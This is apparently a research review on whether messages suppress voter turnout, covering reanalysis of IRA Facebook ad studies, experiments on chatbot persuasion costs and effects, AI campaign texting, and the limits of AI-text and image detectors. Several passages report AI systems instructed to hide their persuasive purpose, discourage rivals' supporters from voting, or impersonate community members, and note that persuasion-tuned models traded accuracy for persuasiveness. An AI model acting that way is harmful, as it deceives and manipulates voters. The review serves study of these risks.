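Research on efforts to raise turnout provides a benchmark for judging claims that messages lower it. *Big if true* (Gelman, Bullock and Sood, 2026) reviews this research and reports that effects usually range from zero to four percentage points. Larger effects are highly unusual and tend to depend on striking messages or a great deal of work. As an example of a claim to doubt, the paper cites a 1987 study which found that merely asking people whether they would vote raised turnout by more than 20 points. One reason for doubt is that researchers and journals tend to emphasise statistically significant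 results. In a small sample, only a very large estimate can reach significance, so the estimates that get attention are often exaggerated.

Gelman and colleagues do not discuss suppression ads, and discouraging someone may be easier than persuading them to vote, because staying home takes no effort. They also mainly criticise claims about trivial stimuli, such as a small picture of a flag, whereas a call to boycott is directly about voting. Even so, a 17-point gap from a few Facebook ads would be more than four times the top of the usual range.

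Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the ads from the characteristics of the people who saw them. They compared nonwhite voters in minority counties of battleground states who saw the ads with others in that group who did not, and with white voters elsewhere who saw the ads although they were apparently not the target. Turnout was lowest among the targeted people who saw the ads, which makes it less likely that race or place alone explains the gap. But the comparison does not explain why the ads missed some people in the targeted group. Those people may not have shared the interests that the advertisers selected, such as "Malcolm X", or may have used Facebook less, and either trait could go with a different likelihood of voting. Kim and colleagues also point out that if targeting were perfect, everyone in the targeted group would have seen the ads, leaving nobody to compare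 them with.

### Where 4.7 million comes from

Kim and colleagues wrote in the study's media brief that suppression ads likely reduced turnout by 1.9% "across the population, equivalent to 4.7 million fewer votes". Many news reports have included this figure.

Dividing 4.7 million by 0.0186 gives about 253 million people. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) cites a Census Bureau figure of 244.8 million adults in 2016, and 1.9% of that is 4.65 million, which rounds to 4.7 million. The estimate therefore seems to apply the drop to every adult in the country, including people who never saw a suppression ad, had no Facebook account or were not citizens. The article's figure for Clinton's lead in the popular vote supports this reading. It is 4.9 million votes, which is 2% of all adults, but her actual lead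 was about 2.9 million, or 2% of the people who voted.

The drop, however, is an estimate for people who saw the ads, because the weighting makes the comparison group resemble them. The number of lost votes should therefore be the number of adults who saw the ads multiplied by the drop in turnout. If only a tenth of adults saw a suppression ad, that is about 470,000 votes instead of 4.7 million.

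The main article does not state what share of participants saw at least one of the ads. Eady and colleagues report that 21% of adults used Twitter in 2016 and that Facebook had roughly 3.5 times as many American users, which would be about 74% of adults. The ads ran on Facebook, so the share who saw them cannot be higher than that. The table uses 245 million adults and the confidence interval calculated above.

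| Share of adults who saw the ads | Votes lost if turnout fell by 0.5 points | By 1.9 points | By 3.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (implied by the published figure) | 1.2 million | 4.7 million | 7.8 million |
| 74% (every Facebook user) | 0.9 million | 3.4 million | 5.8 million |
| 25% | 0.3 million | 1.2 million | 2.0 million |
| 10% | 120,000 | 470,000 | 780,000 |

All of these numbers are based on the assumption that the ads caused the whole gap. The real share must be below 74%, and anyone could calculate it from the data and code that Kim and colleagues deposited in a public archive at the University of Michigan. Until someone does, a journalist can accurately report that people who saw the ads were about two points less likely to vote, but not that the ads reduced turnout by 4.7 million votes.

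A national total of lost votes would not show whether the ads changed the result. Trump won Wisconsin by fewer than 23,000 votes, so a few hundred thousand lost votes nationwide could have mattered if enough of them were in close states and would have gone to Clinton. The study does not estimate how many votes were lost in each state.

### Russian accounts on Twitter

Two studies of the IRA's Twitter accounts found no clear effect on users. In one, Bail and colleagues (2020) surveyed Twitter users in late 2017 and identified those who had interacted with IRA accounts. They found no evidence of a substantial effect on six political attitudes and behaviours, according to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*. They suggested that the accounts mainly reached people whose views were already polarised. The survey covered one month, a year after the election,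 and Twitter had already removed many of the accounts, so the study could not have detected an effect on turnout in 2016.

Eady and colleagues had better data for that purpose. They surveyed 1,496 Twitter users before and after the 2016 campaign and collected the posts in their feeds. Seventy percent of the Russian posts appeared in the feeds of just 1% of users. In the month before the election, users had on average about four Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

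One of their measures came close to capturing suppression. It recorded whether people who had preferred Clinton in April later voted for Trump, chose a third candidate or did not vote. They found no meaningful relationship between this measure and the number of Russian posts in a person's feed. For vote choice alone, they estimated the effect at 0.18 points against Trump, with a range from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 in his favour.

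However, this is weak evidence that the posts had no effect on Black voters. Strong Republicans saw the most Russian posts, about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues caution that the estimates might have differed if the posts had reached other people. They also studied only Twitter, while the IRA's Black personas had their largest audiences on Facebook and Instagram.

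Kim and colleagues add that the two teams measured posts that people might have seen, lumped together everything the IRA published, and relied on self-reported views or votes. These are fair points, so the Twitter findings neither contradict nor support a drop in turnout among people who saw Facebook ads. Ruck and colleagues, whose study Kim and colleagues cite, found that every additional 25,000 retweets of IRA posts preceded a one percent rise in Trump's polls, but this is a correlation over time in national polling, and the study did not measure turnout.

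### Experiments with ordinary political ads

Randomised experiments avoid the bias that comes from advertisers choosing whom to target, but they have tested other kinds of ads. *The impact of digital advertising on turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these experiments. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on ads against Trump and for Biden in five battleground states. It randomly excluded some voters from the campaign, and the researchers compared turnout among nearly two million people, all under 56 and thought to be persuadable. Facebook could match about 60% of the people Acronym wanted to reach, and those people each saw 754 ads on average.

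Turnout was 0.06 points lower among people assigned to see the ads, with a confidence interval from 0.30 points lower to 0.17 points higher. Because only 60% of them could have seen the ads, the drop among people actually reached could be as large as about 0.5 points, well below 1.86. There were no significant effects by race.

A drop of the size that Kim and colleagues report would have shown up in this average. Black voters made up nearly 12% of the two million people in the experiment. If the ads had cut turnout by 17 points among the 60% of Black voters they reached, average turnout across the whole experiment would have fallen by about 1.2 points, four times the largest drop that the confidence interval allows. The average could still hide a small effect in a subgroup.

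There was some evidence that the campaign affected the two candidates' supporters differently. It raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump. Only the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and the drop among Trump leaners could not be distinguished from zero by itself. Kim and colleagues cite this result as a sign that averages conceal effects on particular groups, and the experiment supports that argument. The drop among Trump leaners is also the closest experimental parallel to attacking a candidate in messages aimed at the candidate's own supporters, but it was a fraction of a point after hundreds of ads.

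Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced the results from the original data and code. They then applied a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for groups in which an effect is larger or smaller, and found a larger and statistically significant average effect. Their abstract does not give the effect's size or direction. They attribute the discrepancy to the method and do not think it undermines the original findings, but it does show that the choice of method can turn a null result into a significant one even when ads are assigned at random. Acronym assigned young, Black, Latino and female voters to the control group at higher rates, so any method has to correct for these unequal chances. The five corrections in *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* do not alter any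 conclusion.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, including Kim, 2026) did the reverse by removing ads. For six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen people among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, and the effect did not differ significantly for Black and Hispanic users. A preprint gives the largest plausible effect on turnout as "0.0069 percentage points", but turnout was coded as 0 or 1, so this figure is almost certainly a proportion, equal to about 0.7 percentage points.

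Unan, John and colleagues (2023) ran three randomised trials of ads meant to register groups with low participation, including ethnic minorities, and found no effect on registration (*Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration*).

None of these experiments tested messages designed to stop people voting. In Allcott and colleagues' study, most presidential ads reached a party's own supporters, and 46% asked for donations. Truthout reports that Facebook tightened its rules against suppression content in October 2018, so users probably saw fewer such ads in 2020 than in 2016. A call to boycott the election from someone who seems to belong to the reader's community could affect turnout differently from a campaign ad.

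Still, the experiments give reason to expect modest effects. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that the IRA's spending of about $150,000 on Facebook ads changed turnout enough to affect the outcome in 2016, given how little an $8.9 million ad campaign changed turnout in 2020. That argument covers the ads but not the IRA's unpaid posts, which reached far more people. Suppression ads plausibly reduced turnout slightly among people who saw them, perhaps by less than the 1.86 points in the observational study. A drop of 17 points among the most heavily targeted voters is much harder to believe unless a second study finds it.

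### Whether distrust is the route

If suppression messages do lower turnout, they may do so by exploiting existing distrust. Kim told Barncard that the ads were meant to influence communities that "already have a level of distrust of government and elections", largely because of past obstacles to voting. This explanation fits the history of such messages and the IRA's choice of themes, but none of the studies described here tests it.

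Two claims need separate tests, because a message could exploit existing distrust without increasing it. The first is that a message has more effect on people who already distrust institutions. Testing this requires measuring trust before anyone sees the message, then comparing its effect on people with high and low trust. The second is that the message increases distrust, which then keeps people from voting. Testing this requires measuring trust again afterwards and checking whether the people whose trust fell were the ones who stayed home.

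Kim and colleagues compared effects by race, county and state. Race is a poor substitute for measuring trust, since Black and white adults differ widely in their confidence in the police but hardly at all in their confidence in the national vote count. The study also combined all nonwhite participants into one group, although the reasons for distrust differ between communities. Allcott and colleagues measured whether people thought elections were free and fair, and found that removing political ads made no detectable difference. Few of those ads were likely to have been suppression messages, so the result does not settle either question.

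Other causes could produce the same drop in turnout. A boycott call might persuade a voter who trusts the electoral system but dislikes both candidates. Someone who trusts election officials completely may believe a false claim that people can vote by text, and think they have already voted. These cases would need different responses.

The evidence does not cover threats. Kim and colleagues' four categories do not include intimidation, and the Twitter studies and advertising experiments did not measure it. Yet distrust would most plausibly matter for threats, given how much more Black and Latino adults worry about intimidation at the polls. To test how threats affect turnout without frightening voters themselves, researchers would probably have to compare turnout among people who received a real threatening call or postcard with turnout among similar people the sender happened to miss.

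## Estimating what generative AI changes in cost and targeting

If suppression ads lower turnout by at most one or two percentage points among people who see them, a sender must reach a great many people, or exactly the right ones, to change an election result. Generative AI could help by making messages cheaper, more persuasive or better suited to an audience. Researchers have tested all three, but nearly always with messages meant to build support for a policy or a candidate. In one experiment, researchers instructed a chatbot to argue against voting, and the people who talked to it were no less likely to say they would vote.

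### The cost of getting someone to listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of changing one person's mind with a chatbot and with a campaign video. To be persuaded, a person has to come across a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only the second step, because researchers pay people to take part.

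Chen and colleagues measured the second step in two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies. In the first experiment, some people chatted with an Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that they should. Compared with an unrelated video, each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about five points a month later. In the second experiment, which used a newer model, three issues and real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds, the chatbot was no more persuasive than the ads.

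To measure the first step, the team bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, and running the model added about five cents per conversation. If a conversation raises support by five percentage points, a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one supporter, at a cost of about $74. The team also tried offering people a dollar to chat and calculated the cost of recruiting them through Prolific.

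| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ads inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta ads offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube video ad that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video only because of the effects assumed for each. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in real life, where people may not pay attention. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The team used the 1% figure for the video and applied no discount to the chatbot.

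With these figures, the cost per person persuaded by video is one dollar divided by the share of the effect that survives. At 1% it is $100, but at the median of 14% it is about $7. The cheapest chatbot method costs less per person persuaded than the video only if less than about 2% of the video's effect survives. The team also used the higher of two price estimates for YouTube. At the prices in Google's data, the video would cost between $5 and $16 per person persuaded, even if only 1% of its effect survives.

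The video should perhaps be discounted more heavily, since a person who types replies to a chatbot is at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because people recruited through Prolific engaged more willingly than those from Meta ads. If the 14% discount applied to both methods, the chatbot would cost roughly $340 to $530 per person, compared with $7 for the video.

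Under any of these assumptions, the AI itself accounts for very little of the cost. If the model were free, the $74 would fall to $73. Nearly all the money went on finding people willing to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering a dollar, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the ad to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 of them.

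"Persuaded" here means that one more person supports a policy a month later. The team sometimes calls the cost per person persuaded the cost per vote, but they did not measure votes, and the cost of persuading someone to stay home could be quite different.

Fake community accounts have different costs from a campaign chatbot, because their operators publish posts instead of waiting for people to start a conversation. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) paid only about 1.3 cents for each click on its ads to Black audiences. Its larger expense was presumably staff, and AI could do much of their writing. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot typically wrote 281 words per conversation. If each conversation also cost about five cents, generating an IRA employee's quota of up to 200 comments per shift would cost roughly one dollar, at 30 words per comment. The saving could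 therefore be large, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the wage bill, and the operators would still have to create believable accounts and attract followers.

### The cost compared with human canvassers

Campaigns also pay people to talk to voters, and the best comparison between human persuaders and chatbots comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The team, from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm and paid them £140 an hour to persuade strangers by text chat. The canvassers had typically already held about 10,000 conversations. The strangers received about £12 an hour.

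The paper does not give a cost per person persuaded, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The table assumes that every conversation lasts 14 minutes, the median across the experiments on opinions, and that persuaders never wait for a partner. The costs include the listener's fee and five pence for the AI.

| Persuader | Pay per hour | Immediate effect on opinion (points) | Approximate cost per person persuaded |
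|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | £12 | 4.7 | £120 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | £510 |
| AI | – | 12.8 | £22 |

The canvassers' fee was probably higher than a campaign would pay, but it does not explain the whole gap. Unpaid volunteers as persuasive as the canvassers would still cost about £41 per person persuaded, because each listener is paid £2.80. The AI persuades more people for the same payment per listener. Its cost per person persuaded would rise only to £26 if each conversation cost 50 pence instead of five.

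These figures leave out the harder part of canvassing, which is finding people at home and getting them to talk. They also describe opinions measured right after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. At 1.9 points, the AI would cost about £150 per person persuaded. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

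AI is probably much cheaper than paying people to hold the same text conversations. It is not clearly cheaper than a video ad, and it does not remove the cost of getting people's attention.

### How persuasive AI is

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a large study in which a single AI-written message shifted views on policy by about six points. In another study, messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4 were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. A campaign that can afford consultants therefore saves time and money by using AI but doesn't necessarily get better messages, while a small group without consultants gains more.

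The other kind is a conversation. The largest study of what makes one persuasive is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, the team had 19 models argue about 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both figures are relative, so a 51% gain would turn a shift of 8 points into one of about 12. These methods mattered more than using a larger model or personalising the arguments. They worked by getting the models to present more information, and where they increased persuasiveness they also reduced accuracy.

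AI also had an advantage over human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, without telling people whether their partner was human. In the first three, people rated a policy position before and after the chat. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. At first, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, the most of any human group, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied its answers, they still trailed it by about four points.

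The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the team limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion whether or not the claims were true, and people were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner gave them false information.

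This matters for procedural deception, since a false voting rule also works only if people fail to notice that it is false. The comparison is imperfect, however, because people were judging dozens of policy claims that they could not easily check during the chat, whereas a voter who doubts an election date can look it up.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied real elections by randomly assigning people to a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The table gives the share who said they would vote for a candidate among people who talked to that candidate's chatbot, minus the share among people who talked to the rival's. Each difference therefore combines the effects of two opposing chatbots.

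| Election | Participants | Difference in stated vote (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The American effects were the smallest, perhaps because most people had firm views of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Facts appeared to matter here too. When the researchers told the chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, not to use facts, its effect on voting for him fell by 6.9 points.

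It is unclear how well these results would hold in a campaign. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which might have put them on guard. But according to the supplement to the article, researchers told the American participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards. A voter who believes a chatbot is neutral may be easier to persuade than one who knows a campaign runs it.

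*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans, some of whom read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources favouring the opposing party. The model was less persuasive when people thought it was biased. Community groups might be able to use the same effect by telling people who is behind a message, although the experiment tested a warning about a chatbot, not about a hidden sender.

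### Getting people to act

Opinions do not always lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as asylum and child poverty after talking to an AI for about seven minutes. Signing meant entering a real name and email address on a website and agreeing to receive messages from the organisation. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade people without revealing this purpose.

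In the first experiment, people who talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 points more likely to sign than people who talked to an AI about a neutral topic. In the second, with newer models and different methods of persuasion, the difference was 19.7 points. The effects on donations were smaller.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but it was the least effective of eight methods for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The team found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on action, but this is limited evidence because the first experiment compared only 15 versions and the second only eight. In the second, the effects on signing were also fairly similar, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

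The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among people who already did. It seems easier to prompt people to do something they already favour than to get opponents to act.

In the last of the four experiments comparing AI with human experts, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

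### Tailoring messages and imitating a community

Concern about AI and targeted suppression rests on three claims. They are easy to confuse, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The best-supported claim is that AI can tailor a message to its audience. In the Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues instructed some chatbots to adapt to each person and others to make the same general case to everyone. They found that the first group did adapt, using more storytelling, empathy and references to the person's own concerns. But those chatbots had unusually good information, because participants had just written down which issue mattered most to them and why. A sender who has only a name, an address and a guess at someone's ethnicity has much less information for tailoring a message.

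The effect of tailoring on persuasion is much less certain. In a US test on controversial issues, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that AI-written messages adapted to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The 2025 study of 707 issues also found that personalisation contributed less than training and instructions. In Poland, the effects on vote choice did not differ significantly between personalised and general chatbots. However, the personalised chatbot for Rafał Trzaskowski raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting more than the general one did. The chatbots for his opponent, Karol Nawrocki, did not show the same advantage.

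Some earlier research is more favourable to tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people found AI-written political messages more persuasive when these matched their ideology. They were also willing to donate more to the politician, by about $2 out of $100 for a typical difference in how liberal people were. But Chen and colleagues point out that people's ratings of how persuasive a message is rarely correspond to how much it changes their views.

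Tailoring, or rewriting a message for each audience, also differs from microtargeting, or choosing who sees it. Microtargeting, which the IRA and the organisers of the North Carolina postcards used, can be effective even if everyone sees the same words. Generative AI lets senders tailor messages as well, which seems to add little persuasion beyond choosing the audience well, but they may still do it because it costs almost nothing.

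The third claim, that AI can convincingly imitate a community's voice, has the least support. None of the experiments described here had Black, Latino or other minority participants judge whether an AI-written message came from their own community. The closest evidence comes from the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which the chatbot told some people that it was another participant and others that it was an AI. The two groups were persuaded equally immediately afterwards and almost equally five weeks later.

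That result could mean that a false identity adds nothing, or that people don't care who a stranger in a paid survey claims to be. A fellow member of one's community is a more meaningful identity than "another participant", and the IRA relied on it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from friends can be unusually effective, and that the AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people an audience already trusts.

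The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests a practical limit on impersonation. When the AI wrote short messages at a human pace, people rated it as more human, but it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. An impersonator would face the same trade-off, because an account that replies instantly with 300 words of statistics does not sound like a neighbour. However, the slowed-down AI was still about as persuasive as the debaters, and one operator could run many copies of it at once. AI is therefore more likely to give an impersonator large amounts of competent conversation at low cost than to make each account unusually persuasive.

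People who know a subject well can spot even competent imitation. In 2024 some genuine users recognised AI-assisted comments from STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, as propaganda, though nobody knows how many others read them without noticing.

### The one test of discouraging people from voting

Lin and colleagues came closer than anyone else in this literature to testing suppression messages on voters. In their American experiment before the 2024 election, they instructed each chatbot to make the person prefer its candidate and to change the person's likelihood of voting. The chatbot encouraged people who already supported its candidate to vote and gave the rival's supporters reasons to abstain.

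Participants rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The encouragement had a small effect. Likelihood rose by 2.6 points among Trump supporters who talked to Trump's chatbot and by 2.4 points among Harris supporters who talked to Harris's.

The discouragement had no statistically significant effect. Likelihood of voting rose by 0.4 points among Harris supporters who talked to Trump's chatbot (confidence interval −0.4 to 1.2) and by 0.2 points among Trump supporters who talked to Harris's chatbot (−0.7 to 1.2). Both intervals exclude an average fall of one point or more.

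This evidence is useful, but the conditions differed from those of a real suppression campaign. At least half the participants said they were 100% likely to vote. Their scores had plenty of room to fall, so the scale did not hide an effect, but people who are certain to vote may be the hardest to discourage. The petition experiments also suggest that prior leanings matter, because the AI mostly moved people who already leaned towards acting. By analogy, a message against voting might work mainly on people who already doubt that voting is worthwhile. A community with strong reasons for distrust may include more of them, though no experiment has tested this.

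The American experiment could also have missed a small discouraging effect. It had no group that talked about something unrelated to the election. Discussing the candidates may itself make people more eager to vote, and the discouragement might have cancelled out part of that increase. The chatbot also argued for a candidate the person opposed, which could have annoyed people enough to strengthen their resolve to vote. A fake community account that attacks both parties would avoid that reaction.

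Most importantly, the chatbot gave arguments and did not pose as a member of anyone's community, invent voting rules or threaten people with arrest. The experiment tested something close to a discouragement message, but it has no bearing on procedural deception or voter intimidation. A voter who believes a false election date can miss the election without being persuaded to abstain, and a single short message may be enough to cause the mistake.

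Researchers who repeat the test need a way to protect participants. Lin and colleagues told participants afterwards that the AI had instructions to change their interest in voting, said that voting was a crucial right, and pointed them to official election websites. In their later Canadian and Polish experiments, the chatbots either encouraged people to vote or did not address whether they should.

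The petition results do not justify a higher estimate of how many people AI could keep from voting. Signing takes a minute or two and came straight after the conversation, while an election may be weeks away and people may hear many other messages before then. Abstaining takes no effort, which might make it easier to encourage, but the only direct test found no effect. Evidence on opinions is also a poor guide, since the ability to change minds did not predict the ability to change behaviour. The best current estimate is that one conversation with a chatbot that openly argues for a rival candidate does little or nothing to discourage committed voters from voting. No experiment has estimated the effect on undecided voters or the effect of messages that use deception or threats.

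### What campaigns used in 2024 and 2026

Political advertisers have adopted generative AI quickly. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, had identified 33 ads made or altered with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. By September 4 it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent, according to *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* (Walker, 2026) reported in October that the total had passed 200 ads and $137 million.

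Those sums are estimates of what it cost to show the ads to viewers, so they do not measure how much AI saved in making them. Some of the growth may also come from older ads, because the researchers were still looking for them.

In the September count, 69% of the ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, did not disclose that AI had been used. The true share is probably higher, because the team found some AI ads by searching for AI disclaimers, which made ads with disclosures easier to find. Federal law does not require disclosure, and in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026), who help direct the project, attribute the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws.

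Republican candidates and their allies sponsored 80% of the ads in the September count, and Democrats and their allies sponsored 11%. Many of the ads show opponents in invented scenes. Walker describes one, which had no disclaimer, where New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, walks with New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and tells him not to say "affordable". Attack ads of this kind mislead voters about a candidate, but they are not suppression messages in themselves. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) noted that the ads' effect on voters was still unknown.

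Campaigns have also begun using AI to text voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) describes companies that train chatbots to sound like a candidate. In almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. One company, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had signed up about half of them. Campaigns use the technology mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

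Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that it sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about 1% of the texts, close to the share of people who talked to the chatbot after seeing the Meta ad that offered a dollar. If each conversation had the five-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured after a month, the effort would have changed the views of about 1,000 to 1,500 people. The actual number is probably lower, because people in a paid study are likely to be more attentive.

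Few voters can find out whether they are talking to a chatbot. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message, and New Jersey may adopt a rule on AI and election information. Vendors told NPR that their clients do not like to say publicly that they use chatbots, partly because they are unsure how voters will react. This secrecy makes it hard to know how many campaigns use chatbots or what the chatbots tell people about voting.

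Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. These conversations would be harder to study than ads, because only the two sides and perhaps the messaging company can see them.

Two cases from 2024 each had some elements of an AI-made suppression campaign aimed at a racial group. STOIC's AI-assisted personas included African Americans, but they commented on the war in Gaza. In New Hampshire, a robocall using a clone of President Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote in the state's primary, but it targeted them by party, not by race or ethnicity.

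Neither case combines AI, a message against voting and a racial or ethnic target, and none of the sources on the 2026 campaign described here documents a message that does. That is weak evidence that nobody has sent one. The Wesleyan count covers ads on television and digital services, and its published figures do not break them down by intended audience. It could easily miss a text sent to a few thousand phones or a voice message shared in a private chat group. Election offices and community groups would be more likely to hear of such a message first, from the people who received it.

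## Detecting AI-made messages and tracing who sent them

When a voter forwards a suspicious message to an election office, staff may want to know whether AI made it, whether it is part of a coordinated operation, and who sent it. Each question needs its own evidence. A volunteer who struggles with English may use AI to write an accurate reminder to vote, and one person can text a false date to thousands without using AI. The office can correct a false date straight away, but lawyers, platforms and journalists need answers before they accuse anyone.

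### AI-written text

Most text detectors give a passage a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The score typically measures how predictable the words are to a language model, since AI tends to choose more predictable words than people do. Designers set the threshold by testing the detector on human writing and deciding what share of false alarms to accept, such as 1%.

A detection threshold that works on long passages can fail on short ones, because an average over a few words varies more than an average over many. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculated the effect for detectors whose average score on human writing is the same at every length. Suppose the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above that average, so that it wrongly flags 1% of human passages. If the passages are a quarter as long, the standard deviation of their scores doubles. The same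 threshold is then 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and it wrongly flags 12% of human passages.

They also tested three real detectors on encyclopaedia articles, news and product reviews. The best was Binoculars, which compares how predictable the same text is to two language models. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms on passages of about 150 words, it flagged 29% of human passages of about seven words. Setting a separate threshold for each length corrected the false alarm rate, but Binoculars then caught only about a fifth of AI passages of 40 words. Janga and Zhan propose that detectors give no verdict on texts too short to judge.

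False alarms also depend on who is writing. On passages of about 40 words, another of the three detectors flagged 13% of human text from Wikipedia and under 1% from news articles at the same threshold. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports a test of 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each paired with a professionally edited version. The false-positive rate on human writing ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Neither study tested posts in African American English or in a mix of Spanish and English, so a low published error rate may not apply to such posts.

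Some commercial detectors do much better on long, formal text than on political posts. GPTZero and Pangram rarely flagged college application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). In *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025), GPTZero correctly classified 94.5% of an equal mix of human posts and posts by OpenAI's GPT-4o. With posts from a customised version of GPT-4o, its accuracy was 49%, no better than guessing. Even a detector trained on the customised model's own output reached only 72%.

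### Images and voices

Image detectors have trouble with images from new generators. One detector, B-Free, was 99% accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, but 72% accurate on images from the much newer GPT-Image-2, according to *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026).

AI images that people actually share are even harder to detect. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, often as evidence for a claim, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. The detector B-Free caught 36% of the AI images. At least three quarters of the 24 detectors tested classified the same 37% of the AI images as real. Small edits were particularly hard to detect, such as the removal of two parked vehicles from a photograph to suggest that a fire hazard was gone.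 General-purpose chatbots did better on average than specialised detectors but still missed about half of the AI images. The collection includes only images whose origin someone had documented, so error rates for all images in circulation could differ.

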